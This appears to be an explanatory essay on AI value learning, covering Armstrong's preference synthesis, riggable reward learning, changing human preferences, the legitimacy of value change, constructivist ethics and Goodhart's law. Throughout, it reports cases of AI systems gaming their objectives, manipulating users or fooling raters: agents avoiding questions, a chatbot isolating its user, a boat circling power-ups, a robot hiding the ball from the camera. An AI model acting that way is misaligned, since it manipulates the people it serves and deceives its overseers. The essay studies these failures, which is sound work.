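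On this view, a good assistant would explain both choices to Ruth, answer her questions honestly and wait for her decision before doing anything to her lungs. It would not need an exchange rate to do this. But if she were unconscious and a surgeon wanted an answer, the standard of a good assistant would not be enough to settle it without a further rule about what she would have chosen. The standards are also only as stable as the agreement behind them, so people can correct them, but whoever has the most bargaining power can also rewrite them.

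Armstrong's agenda contains a partial reply. He grants that a system working as a tool under human judgment can put off the problem of defining a person's preferences. But as AI systems become more powerful, he expects people to face unfamiliar situations in which their judgment is a worse guide and is easier to manipulate. He also thinks that defining concepts such as manipulation may require a simplified utility function. If so, a norm against manipulating Ruth would depend on a simplified version of the utility function it was supposed to replace. That simplified function would only have to distinguish persuading her from manipulating her, which it could do without assigning a value to her lungs.

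## Influence on values that are still forming

A helper that waits for Ruth's decision can still affect what she decides. Armstrong warned that a question can create a preference where there was none, and that longer conversations can create more extreme ones. This matters most when the questioner benefits more from some answers than others. A learner rewarded for satisfying Ruth's preferences does, because some preferences are much easier to satisfy. If Ruth comes to want cigarettes without regret, the learner can earn its reward by buying them for her every morning, whereas helping her quit would take months of difficult work and might fail.

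Armstrong's short hypothetical questions limit how far a questioner can push the person answering. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) addresses the questioner's incentive to push, working out when a learner can raise its score by changing what it learns.

### Riggable learning

Learning can be modeled as a rule that takes a history h, the record of what the learner did and observed, and assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R. The learner tries to score well on whichever reward function it ends up with.

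In one example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine and asks one parent, whose answer settles the matter. Banking is easier to succeed in, so its reward is 10 and the reward for medicine is 1. Whether the child can exploit this difference depends on what each parent would say.

| What the child believes | What choosing a parent changes | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Nothing, because either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
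| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other | Possibly the answer, but not its odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banking and the father medicine | The career itself | Riggable |

Learning is unriggable if the reward function the learner can expect to end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever it does. Uninfluenceable learning meets a stricter condition. The environment μ (here, what each parent would say) must fix the probability of each reward function, so that the learner's actions only provide evidence about μ:

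P(R | h) = the sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The second row of the table fails this condition. In a world where the mother would say banking and the father medicine, asking her makes banking certain and asking him makes medicine certain, so that world does not determine which career is right.

In the third row, suppose that asking the mother also takes one point off the child's score, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. But asking the father would have scored higher on both the banking reward (10 against 9) and the medicine reward (1 against 0). The child has accepted a guaranteed loss on both reward functions to end up with the easier one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable learning never leads to such a loss, and that any riggable process would lead to one if its rewards were relabelled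 in a suitable way.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the point if the other side wins. Either way, its reward function has a 50% chance of favouring white, so the learning is unriggable. The program will reverse the rule because losing at chess deliberately is much easier than winning.

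Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each move lowered the score by 0.1. When both parents would have answered "medicine", the agent learned not to ask. Its learning rule gave each career half the weight until it had an answer, so it could walk straight to the money and score 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. The same walk scored −0.1 under the reward function for medicine. A helper that could predict that Ruth would ask for help with stopping might gain in the same way by never raising the subject.

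Their remedy is to base the reward on something the learner cannot affect. If designers tell a system to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If they tell it to maximize what someone would have written had nobody switched the system on, it gains nothing by forging the note. The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In the grid experiments, the agent had to pursue the career it would have learned by going straight to the mother.

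This method does not require the mother to be right. If the designers had used the father instead, the other career would have counted as correct whenever the parents disagreed. The method stops the learner from changing the target, but the designer still chooses it. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants Ruth to be able to correct the result.

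### Overriding a person

Even a fixed target does not protect Ruth from manipulation. If the target is for her to stop smoking, a helper might achieve it by showing her a forged X-ray, which would manipulate her without changing the target.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose a test for this in an appendix to their paper on planners and rewards. Their example is a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they like it. In their model, an AI can leave a person alone or make her behave as though she were maximizing a different reward function. The second option could stand for propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. Her new behaviour could mean that she now wants something new and pursues it rationally, or that she still wants what she always did, represented by R, and the AI has overridden her. On the second interpretation, an AI overrides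 a person when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by R.

An AI that is nearly certain of R can still gain by overriding her. Suppose it gives a 99% chance to R, by which the best possible outcome for Ruth is worth 50, and a 1% chance that whatever she pursues after manipulation is what she really wants. It finds a simple craving it could create in her, worth 100 by the second standard and 49.6 by R. Creating the craving has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.6, or about 50.1, which is more than 50. These figures are invented, but the AI can search through every possible craving for one that gives this result.

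The test has two weaknesses. First, it requires R, so no one can use it without first settling what Ruth wants. If R represents her concern for her health, the cigarette advertisement counts as overriding her, but if R represents her craving, an honest health warning that makes her miserable might count instead. Second, the definition has no neutral starting point. An AI that fails to make Ruth perfectly rational also counts as overriding her, so it could lower her regret by taking over her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their model does not capture mental integrity or self-determination, which most people would expect such a test to protect.

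### Which version of a person should judge

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop the assumption that a person has a single reward function R. Their model adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects her evaluations, such as her beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. If one course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the AI can take it. Otherwise, somebody has to choose which reward functions count.

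Bob, for example, doesn't want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, and rates being shown one at −100. Once he has seen one, he becomes a believer and rates each further one at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, three conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI does best by converting him.

Most people would say that the converted Bob's ratings shouldn't count, but the numbers don't justify excluding them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe influence that seems desirable, as when a child hates her first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. They compare eight objectives an AI could have when a person's reward function can change.

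| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI may hold her to old views, or change her while pursuing them |
| Natural shifts | The people she would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help her improve on that course, and may still influence her badly |
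| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how her preferences develop | Often the AI can do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still offer clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer selects | The designer has to justify the selection, and pursuing it may still change her |
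| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often the AI can do nothing |

Under ParetoUD, an AI may act only if no possible version of the person would prefer that it had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where any change that is better for one version would be worse for another.

The problem with initial reward is the least obvious, since an AI that optimizes only for a person's initial preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet, and he finds that he hates it. An assistant that follows his original preferences should keep him writing, although he now rates every day of it at −10.

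Carroll and colleagues think existing systems resemble several of these objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. Training on human feedback comes close to final reward, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them, so it may reward flattery. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is a privileged reward. Armstrong's U_H seems closest to initial reward, because it represents a person's preferences at roughly one moment. Derek's case is therefore a problem for it, unless the questions about his preferences had also revealed how much he would mind being unhappy.

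No planning horizon is safe either. A system that looks further ahead will avoid clickbait, which attracts readers today and loses their trust later. But it will also choose Bob's conversion, which only begins to yield a benefit at the third step.

ParetoUD is the most cautious objective that still allows some influence, but it gives a veto to versions of a person that only manipulation could produce. If some possible Ruth is so attached to cigarettes that she would resent any help quitting, the AI may not offer that help to the actual Ruth. Carroll and colleagues accept that the objective is often too conservative. They also note that their reward functions cannot directly evaluate a change from one reward function to another. Ruth's wish to lose her craving is a preference about such a change, and a model that included it could distinguish her case from Bob's, because she wants the change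 and he doesn't.

### What makes a change legitimate

Philosophers discuss the same puzzle in ordinary life. The blog essay *choosing for changing selves i* describes a would-be parent who expects that having a child will change her values, and who has to decide whether her current or future values should guide the choice.

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, argues that a realistic account of human values has to treat them as malleable. In the rest of *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she says AI designers should ensure that their systems neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. In her account, the legitimacy of a change depends on the process that produced it, not on the resulting values.

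Her example of a legitimate change is Daniel, who fell asleep at a jazz concert but suspected that he was missing something. He spent weeks listening attentively and came to love the music. Elsa also came to love jazz, but after joining a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Since both now love jazz, whether the change was legitimate must depend on how it happened.

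Several criteria might explain the difference. We can test them by comparing Daniel with Owen, an invented user of a companion chatbot. The chatbot's training rewards it for time spent in conversation, and Owen talks to it longer when it hints that his friends don't understand him. After a year he no longer sees them and says the chatbot is all he needs.

One criterion is that the person endorsed the change beforehand. Daniel did, in a sense, since he set out to appreciate jazz, but he could not yet know what he would be appreciating. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can rationally pursue a value they only partly grasp, and Ammann relies on her account. Owen's case fails the criterion because he never agreed to lose his friends. But by this criterion, the parents of a child who hated her first piano lessons and became a happy musician would also be wrong.

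We can't distinguish the two men by asking whether they later endorse the influence, because both are glad of what happened. This test fails in the cases where it matters most, because influence that is thorough enough also changes the values a person uses to judge it.

Reversibility works better if it means being able to stop while the change is under way. Daniel could have given up after any concert, and Owen could have deleted the app on any evening, though this got harder each month. A commenter on Ammann's essay pointed out that some good changes don't allow stopping, just as it can be dangerous to halt halfway across a hanging bridge. If Ruth asked a clinic to keep her away from cigarettes for two weeks, even if she begged for one, and the clinic did so, few people would think it had wronged her. Ammann took the commenter's point seriously, but was wary of appealing to what an idealized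 version of the person would accept, because there might be several such versions.

Transparency also favours Daniel, whose friend was open about her enthusiasm. Owen did not know what the chatbot's training rewarded, and might have left if he had. But people can knowingly become dependent, as Ruth's smoking shows, since every packet she buys carries a warning that smoking is addictive.

Ammann proposes that legitimacy depends on how far the person directed the process and could correct its course. She presents this as a starting point and tests it on the case of Finley, who became obsessed with jazz after an algorithm kept recommending videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't seek the change and the company profited from it, so she places the case between legitimate and illegitimate. She accepts that her criterion will sometimes rule out good outcomes. Under it, pressing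 a button that made everyone in the world peaceful would be illegitimate, unless the button somehow respected each person's control over the change.

### A safe result that Ruth rejects

Armstrong's suggestion that an AI might "subtly manipulate" a person towards a safe U_H is a hard case here. He made it because he expected people to answer, "No machine will tell me what my preferences are".

Uninfluenceable learning would not prevent the manipulation. If the learner has already fixed U_H from Ruth's answers on Monday, changing her mind on Tuesday does not alter U_H but only makes her agree with it. Ruth's own preferences might prevent the manipulation, since Armstrong notes that most people have preferences against an AI forcibly rewriting them. But U_H weighs those preferences against others, and a gentle nudge might lower U_H only slightly.

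The manipulation fails the test of transparency because it works only if Ruth doesn't notice it. It also fails the test of endorsement beforehand because her first reaction is to refuse. It passes the test of endorsement afterwards, which is a good reason to distrust that test. Besides the risk that people find out, the manipulation could hide a misunderstanding. Ruth's refusal may be a reflex, or it may be the only sign that the learner has misunderstood her, and a learner that removes such refusals cannot find out which.

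### Legitimacy without true values

Someone who believes that people have true values can say that manipulation leads them away from those values. If people have no true values, it is less clear what manipulation leads them away from.

Ammann takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions, and that suggests an answer. An election can be free or rigged even if no fact makes one candidate the right choice. In the same way, a change in Ruth's values can be fair or unfair even if no result is the correct one.

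Ruth's indecision about mechanical lungs shows how this would work. As before, she wants the operation if she hears the comparison with glasses first, and refuses it if she hears the warning first. If the order is left to chance, either result seems legitimate, though anyone who thinks she has true values on the matter must say that at least one is a mistake. Now suppose a helper presents the comparison with glasses first because operations are easy to arrange. Both arguments are sound enough and Ruth hears them openly, but the helper has rigged the outcome.

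Whether an influence is legitimate can therefore depend partly on whether the influencer gains from a particular answer, which is a matter of fact. But a cult may gain nothing from Elsa's love of jazz and still take away her control, so legitimacy also depends on normative assumptions about how much control a person must keep and which influences count as taking it away. These assumptions are easier to agree on than an account of what Ruth truly wants, because people who disagree about smoking can agree that nobody should forge an X-ray.

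### Influence in systems people already use

Bob and Derek are invented, and the agents that avoided asking a parent were tested on a grid of twelve squares. Examples like these show that an objective can go wrong, but not how often it does or how much real people's values change. Carroll and colleagues call for studies with real human data. They also cite documented influence, such as flattery by language models and clickbait in recommender systems, which they consider consistent with their model. This is weaker evidence about values, since a person can enjoy a compliment or click on a headline without coming to want anything new.

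Developers already train systems to increase engagement and purchases, and Carroll and colleagues expect that commercial incentives will often conflict with users' well-being. But developers also train systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, to improve learning or emotional well-being. These systems have to change their users to be useful, so a ban on all influence would rule them out too.

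## Constructivism in moral philosophy

Ammann judges a change in someone's values by how it came about, without comparing the result to an independent standard. Constructivism, a family of views in moral philosophy, has a similar structure. Constructivists hold that a claim about what is right, or about what someone has reason to do, is true if it follows from a suitable procedure or from the standpoint of someone who values things. They think there is no further truth for the procedure or standpoint to match. Armstrong also describes his utility function U_H as constructed, so the philosophers' arguments bear on it.

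### Rawls, Korsgaard and Street

John Rawls thought that the just principles for a society are the ones its people would choose without knowing their own class, talents or religion. He held in *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980) that there are no facts about justice apart from such a procedure. Justice, in his view, is like the outcome of a series of fair bets, where no division of the money is the fair one in advance and any result is fair because the betting was fair. When two people share a pizza, by contrast, equal slices are the fair outcome however they cut it, so they can check any method by measuring the slices.

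Rawls built the moral assumption that citizens are free and equal into his procedure, which is why they have to choose without knowing their advantages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* credits him with bringing constructivism into current debates about the status of morality, but adds that his focus on justice has tended to obscure the general constructivist view.

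Christine Korsgaard tried to reach moral conclusions without assuming any values. She starts from the claim in *The Sources of Normativity*, quoted in Samuel's *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, that the human mind is "essentially reflective". When Ruth, a reluctant smoker, craves a cigarette, she can ask whether the craving gives her a reason to smoke. To answer, she needs some idea of who she is, perhaps a mother or a good colleague, that makes some actions worth doing. She could give up any one of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reason to do anything. Korsgaard infers that Ruth must value her own nature as a being who needs reasons, and then argues that she must value the same nature in other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes this Kantian kind of constructivism as the most ambitious, because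 its obligations bind all rational beings, whatever they want.

Sharon Street accepts that reasons come from the standpoint of someone who values things, but denies that this standpoint commits everyone to morality. In her *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), something is a reason for a person if her judgment that it is one survives checking against her other judgments about reasons. Suppose Ruth thinks she has a decisive reason to quit smoking, and knows she cannot quit while she carries a packet of cigarettes in her bag. If she judged that she had no reason at all to remove the packet, that judgment would not survive. A smoker who did not care about her health might have no such reason. Street's version is called Humean, after David Hume. Walden describes the dispute between Humean and Kantian constructivists as one about what can make a normative judgment correct. Kantians point to practical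 reason as such, a faculty all agents share. For Humeans, if nothing in your own values counts against someone's suffering, there is no ground for saying that you have a reason to ease it.

Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, also rejects the usual definition of constructivism in terms of a procedure, and prefers to define it by what follows from a practical standpoint. On her definition, a procedure is like long division, which helps people find the answer but does not make it correct.

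| View | Starting point | What makes an answer correct | Can it vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Free and equal citizens | They would choose it without knowing their own position | Not among citizens of one society |
| Korsgaard | Any agent's need for reasons | Being an agent commits her to it | Not for basic moral obligations |
| Street | One person's judgments about reasons | Those judgments entail it | Yes, between people |
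| Armstrong | One person's preferences and the designers' defaults | The synthesis produces it | Yes, between people and between sets of defaults |

### How close preference synthesis comes

Armstrong's view is closest to Street's. Both start with what one person values and use some of her attitudes to correct others. Armstrong's approach also resembles that of Rawls, whose procedure settles conflicts between people. *The Politics of the Self* argues that something like the circumstances of justice, the conditions that make people need rules for living together, also exists within one person. Ruth has conflicts within herself as well as with her colleagues, and Armstrong's synthesis offers a way to reconcile her craving with her concern for her health.

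Street would not treat the craving as Armstrong does. For her, valuing is what counts, and valuing something involves taking it to be a reason. Ruth can crave a cigarette while judging that the craving is no reason to smoke. Under Armstrong's weighting, the craving can still outweigh her wish to be rid of it if that wish is weak. Armstrong could give a settled judgment a large weight, but his weights measure how strongly Ruth feels, and people can hold a judgment firmly without feeling much about it.

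His designers also add premises that Ruth may reject. As Armstrong acknowledges, one of these is that preferences about extreme situations should get less weight. Suppose Ruth is certain that nobody may torture a prisoner, even to save a city. The synthesis discounts this belief because such cases are rare and strange. On Street's account, the belief has whatever weight Ruth's own standpoint gives it.

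The period over which the learner collects preferences is another outside choice. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains except those on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a version, distinguished by Street, in which he regrets his indifference as soon as Tuesday arrives, so his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. Suppose he must choose between an agonizing operation on Tuesday and a slightly painful one on Wednesday. On Monday he rates the agony at 0 and the slight pain at −1. On Tuesday he rates them at −10 and −1. A learner that uses only Monday's ratings chooses the agonizing operation. One that adds the two days' ratings chooses the slightly painful operation, which totals −2 against −10. With Street's theory we can work out what follows from each day's standpoint, but that does not settle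 which standpoint a helper should serve.

Armstrong resembles Rawls more than Street because he builds substantive assumptions into the procedure. Street calls this restricted constructivism and objects that it leaves the status of those assumptions unexplained. Armstrong answers that they are choices, which he makes openly, but this means that Ruth's values do not entail everything in her U_H.

Designers could reduce the difference by running the synthesis under many defaults and keeping the results that never change. In the sorting example, once the robot's meta-preferences have adjusted the weights, eleven eggs are worth more than nine cubes whatever the default weight d is, but the exact value of an egg depends on d. A helper could act on results that don't change with the default and treat the others as open, although a result that holds under every default the designers tried might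 still change under one they didn't think of.

Street's theory would also have to become more precise. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, argues that she needs to explain what normative claims mean. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) try to supply an explanation, because they think the lack of a clear one is the most plausible reason constructivism's status is so unclear. They warn that constructivism might collapse into a better-known view when pressed on traditional questions. Armstrong's formula, by contrast, has many arbitrary parts, but anyone can calculate what it implies.

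### Shmagents, ties and Caligula

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) objects to deriving norms from what it is to be an agent. Suppose Korsgaard is right that every agent must value humanity. A skeptic could answer that they are happy to be a "shmagent", someone just like an agent but without this commitment. Unless the skeptic has some reason to be an agent instead, the derivation gives them no reason to be moral.

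Defenders reply that nobody can opt out of agency, because only agents can ask for reasons. Enoch thinks that being unable to leave a game does not give anyone a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards force her to play chess can understand that the aim is checkmate and still wonder why she should care about winning. The reply seems to show that the sceptic is in an odd position, but not that she is wrong. *Kantian constitutivism and the limits of agency* (2025), a thesis, concludes that this attempt to ground norms in agency cannot answer every question about the status of morality.

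The objection is weaker against Street, since she doesn't try to derive morality from agency. Street holds that if someone sets aside all her values and asks whether she ought to have any, she has also set aside every standard she could use to answer the question.

Preference synthesis is more vulnerable than either. Ruth may be unable to stop being an agent, but she can easily reject a formula that uses weighted squares and gives unconnected groups of options equal averages. Having preferences does not commit her to caring about U_H rather than the function that plain squares would give. She might accept U_H for practical reasons, as people accept an arbitrator, but its authority would then come from her acceptance.

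Indeterminacy is a problem for both Street and Armstrong. Suppose Ruth judges that health should come before pleasure, that the cigarette with her colleagues is worth having, and that smoking it would put pleasure before health. She can consistently keep any two of these judgments but not all three, and consistency doesn't determine which one she should drop. If she drops the judgment about the cigarette, she has no reason to smoke. If she drops either of the others, she still has one.

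Street's answer is roughly that the more deeply held judgment takes precedence, where depth depends on how strongly Ruth holds the judgment and how central it is to her other judgments. This resembles Armstrong's weights and raises the same difficulty. If her view about health is central but weakly held, and her view about the cigarette is strongly held but isolated, somebody has to say how much centrality makes up for a lack of strength. Street can accept that in some cases there is no fact about what Ruth has reason to do, but Armstrong needs a number for every world, so his procedure uses a default in those cases.

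The best-known objection to Street concerns Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make others suffer, knows all the relevant facts and has perfectly consistent values. Korsgaard can say he has overlooked a commitment he has as an agent. Street accepts that his own standpoint may give him no reason to stop. She replies that such a creature is far stranger than he first appears, since cruel people in real life also have attachments and doubts that count against their cruelty. She adds that other people have excellent reasons, from their own standpoints, to stop him. Many readers find this insufficient because they think he is making a mistake, which Street has to deny.

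Armstrong similarly admits that if the person "is evil, then U_H will reflect that evilness". This is a bigger problem for him than for Street. Street's theory implies that Caligula has reason to torture people, but not that anyone should help him, whereas a machine that maximizes Caligula's U_H would help him.

Armstrong's agenda does not cover how to combine different people's utility functions, but he suggests removing anti-altruistic preferences first, partly on game-theoretic grounds. Suppose Caligula's wish to see someone tortured has weight 10 and the victim's wish to avoid it has weight 8. Adding them favours torture by 2, but removing Caligula's wish leaves only the victim's, so the total is against torture. The reason for removing it does not come from Caligula's values, but Street could accept the removal without inconsistency, because the designers would be acting from their own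 standpoints, in which his wishes count for nothing.

### What evolution may have done to our values

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution has had a tremendous influence on what people value, and that moral realists cannot explain how this influence relates to independent moral truths. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to be right. If realists say that evolution favoured people who perceived moral truths, they are making a scientific claim that competes with a simpler explanation. On that explanation, people came to value their children because parents who did so raised more of them, whether or not the children had value independently of anyone's attitudes.

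Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism by considering whether pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If so, evolution pushed our judgments roughly towards the truth by making us enjoy and value what helped us survive. If not, realists can accept that evolution misled us. Either way, he argues, the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts that realists already faced about moral knowledge. In the second case, however, a project that teaches our values to a machine would risk teaching it our mistakes.

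Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for AI. They compare evolution to a pill that makes someone believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Learning about the pill removes her justification for the belief but doesn't show that it is false. In its most ambitious form, the argument is that our values are mistaken throughout and that we cannot correct them. If so, designers could not reasonably guess which values to give a machine. Telling it to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would not help, because they would choose that instruction using the same discredited judgment.

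Dale and Saad consider such global arguments the least plausible kind. Narrower arguments target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species, and leave other values that we can use to correct the mistake.

Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism fully avoids evolutionary debunking, even though evolution could not have led us away from truths that depend on our own attitudes. Constructivists usually mean the claim that moral facts depend on attitudes to be true independently of attitudes, so the same suspicion applies to it. Evolutionary evidence also matters for those constructivists who let fully informed reflection decide what is right. In Dale and Saad's example, someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up the belief under fully informed reflection because of how it evolved. Evidence about its origin is then evidence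 against it, even on a constructivist view. Armstrong's synthesis would use such evidence only if the person cared about it, for instance because she had a strong wish to be free of bias.

An AI system that responds to these arguments raises practical problems. If designers shield it from the arguments during training, it may change its values when it encounters them after deployment. If they teach it to distrust values with a suspect origin, it may notice that its own values came from human engineers, whom evolution also shaped. According to Dale and Saad, inverse reinforcement learning offers little help because the experts whose reasoning the system might learn from disagree with one another.

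They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks that can act only when most or all of its members agree. To test the idea, they would tune three copies of GPT-4 to be a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common sense, and show them fabricated evidence that evolution explains the belief that early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill a hypothetical person in return for a slightly larger budget, and one vote against would prevent it.

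The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each independently had a 10% chance of accepting the bad argument, all three would accept it once in a thousand votes. If they shared a weakness from their common training, the figure could be as high as one in ten. Dale and Saad also point out that the design assumes doing nothing is safe, which is false in combat or on a motorway.

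### Armstrong's argument from risk

Armstrong warns that it is "highly dangerous" to assume that values are discovered without having a method for discovering them. The danger is easiest to see in a learner that is sure a true answer exists and treats Ruth's objections as errors in the data. Armstrong's argument is about what to build, so it does not require realism to be false. Dale and Saad consider a similar move, in which someone starts from realism and turns to attitude-dependent values if alignment then looks impossible. Armstrong can accept their objection that the difficulty of a problem under realism is no evidence that realism is false.

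His argument depends on construction being safer even if moral facts exist, which is less certain. A faithful synthesis of people's values will be roughly right if those values are roughly right, but it will reproduce their errors if they are badly wrong. Dale and Saad note that humans have been cruel enough in the past that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one.

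Their argument about correction suggests a better version of the argument from risk. They compare civilization to a child with a long life ahead, who can make many mistakes as long as none is permanent. For the same reason, they would rather have AI systems change their values too little in response to arguments than too much, as long as people can correct the systems later. This reasoning counts equally against a system that acts as though it has discovered the truth and one that treats a constructed function as final. Armstrong chose a utility function largely because it resists change.

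### Whether realists would build the same thing

Armstrong also claims that realism and anti-realism are at first almost identical in practice once a designer takes meta-preferences into account. Realists usually have some idea of what would show that realism had failed, and anti-realists still want to simplify and organize their moral intuitions. Both would therefore begin with what people think and try to make it consistent.

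The claim is plausible for someone who already wants to correct her own moral errors, but for other people the designs diverge early. Suppose a man feels, with weight 5, that animals exist for human use and, with weight 2, that their suffering matters. Armstrong's synthesis favours the stronger feeling unless some meta-preference opposes it. A realist treats both feelings as evidence about a fact and asks which is more reliable. If the stronger feeling comes from a bias towards our own species, she may discount it heavily, even if the man doesn't mind being biased.

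Recent writing about AI also uses the theories to justify different projects. *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (2025) treats realism as a search for stable regularities and constructivism as the study of how institutions shape which values persist. This constructivism differs from Street's, since an institution can sustain a value that nobody's own judgments support. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) is closer to Rawls. It proposes that AI systems approximate the agreements affected people would reach, using shortcuts where a full negotiation would take too many resources.

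*Against Coercion* argues that if moral truths are objective and AI systems are rational agents, a system will depart from our values only where our list of values fails to match the truth. Its alignment would be voluntary, and people would have to reconsider the moral status of such systems. This is nothing like the system Armstrong would build. The argument also assumes that all rational agents will recognize the same moral truths, which Street disputes. If she is right, a perfectly rational machine could start from other values and never come to share ours.

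## Judging success without true values to match

If Ruth has no true values, her designers need another way to tell a good result from a bad one. The usual way assumes that she has a true utility function, V, and that a learner succeeds to the extent that its own function, U, matches V. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers typically describe quite different dangers in these terms. Whether a system deceives its developers or carries the wrong goal into a new setting, researchers treat the problem as a mismatch between the learned function and the intended one, and try to fix it by bringing the two closer together.

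### Goodhart's law with a true target

Goodhart's law is the main reason to think that even a small mismatch is dangerous. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original version, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Steiner illustrates several ways this can happen with a government that judges schools by a test of 100 questions. If the government copies the highest-scoring school, it partly copies that school's luck. If a school teaches only the 100 questions, its scores no longer reflect what pupils know, which is called extremal Goodhart. Handing out the answers raises scores without teaching anything, and a head teacher who knows how the government judges schools can keep weak pupils at home on test day.

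Figures from a commenter on one of Armstrong's posts can be applied to Ruth's free time. She has 20 free hours a week and spends 2 exercising and 10 with her daughter. V counts an hour of exercise as 1 and an hour with her daughter as 2, so it starts at 22. U counts only exercise, because Ruth's time with her daughter has never varied and the learner has not picked up that it matters. As a helper fills her idle hours with exercise, V rises to 30. After ten hours of exercise, each further hour comes out of her time with her daughter, and at 20 hours V has fallen to 20, below its starting value, while U has kept rising.

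Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study this pattern in systems that learn from rewards and propose a way to measure its size. Past some critical point, further optimization of the proxy lowers performance on the true objective. Ruth's critical point is at ten hours, but only because V counts an hour with her daughter as 2. If it counted as 1, V would level off at 20, and if it counted as 0.5, V would keep rising to the end. So if there is no fact about how Ruth trades one kind of hour against the other, there is also none about whether the helper has gone too far.

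### Goodhart's law between models

In *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner calls the usual picture Absolute Goodhart because it compares a learner with fixed values. His replacement, Relative Goodhart, compares one reasonable model of a person with other reasonable models of her. A learner then fails when it follows one model into situations that the others rate badly.

In the exercise example, the designers could keep all three models of Ruth, which value an hour with her daughter at 2, 1 or 0.5. Each fits her past behaviour, since she has never given up any of that time. All three imply that more exercise is better up to ten hours, but beyond that they give different answers. The designers can therefore see where problems start without knowing V. Steiner thinks this is a large advantage, because nobody can inspect the true values, whereas anyone can compute what several models imply.

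Many failures are so obvious that they count as failures under both versions of the law. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score. The boat learned to circle three power-ups forever, crashing and on fire, and never finished the race. The system's designers had mispredicted what it would do, and any sensible model of them implies that they wanted it to race.

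The two versions differ on harder cases. *Goodhart: Endgame* adds three kinds of bad behaviour to the usual picture: modelling people in a way they object to, settling conflicts between models in a way they dislike, and pushing the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. Steiner asks four questions about any proposed method, and his answers for three families of methods are roughly as follows.

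| Method | Does it respond to a broad range of values? | Can people's meta-preferences change it? | Does it stay near familiar situations? | Does it avoid obvious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People approve or reject the AI's plans | Yes, with enough human effort | Doubtful | Only if the supervisors insist | Yes, while they understand the plans |
| Limits on large side effects | Hardly | Only by adjusting a few settings | Yes | Not in familiar situations |
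| Imitation of human reasoning | Yes | Some important ones | About as well as people do | Slightly better than people do |

These are judgments about broad families of methods, and most are not backed by experiments. One entry does have an example, in which people trained a simulated robot to pick up a ball by rating its attempts. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which fooled the raters.

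### Whether losing the target makes things worse

A commenter on Steiner's opening essay thought that applying Goodhart's law to AI had never required true values to exist. The commenter saw the law as an impossibility result, and thought that an impossibility proof should assume the most favourable conditions. If a proxy goes wrong even when there are true values V for it to approximate, the difficulty remains without V and probably gets worse.

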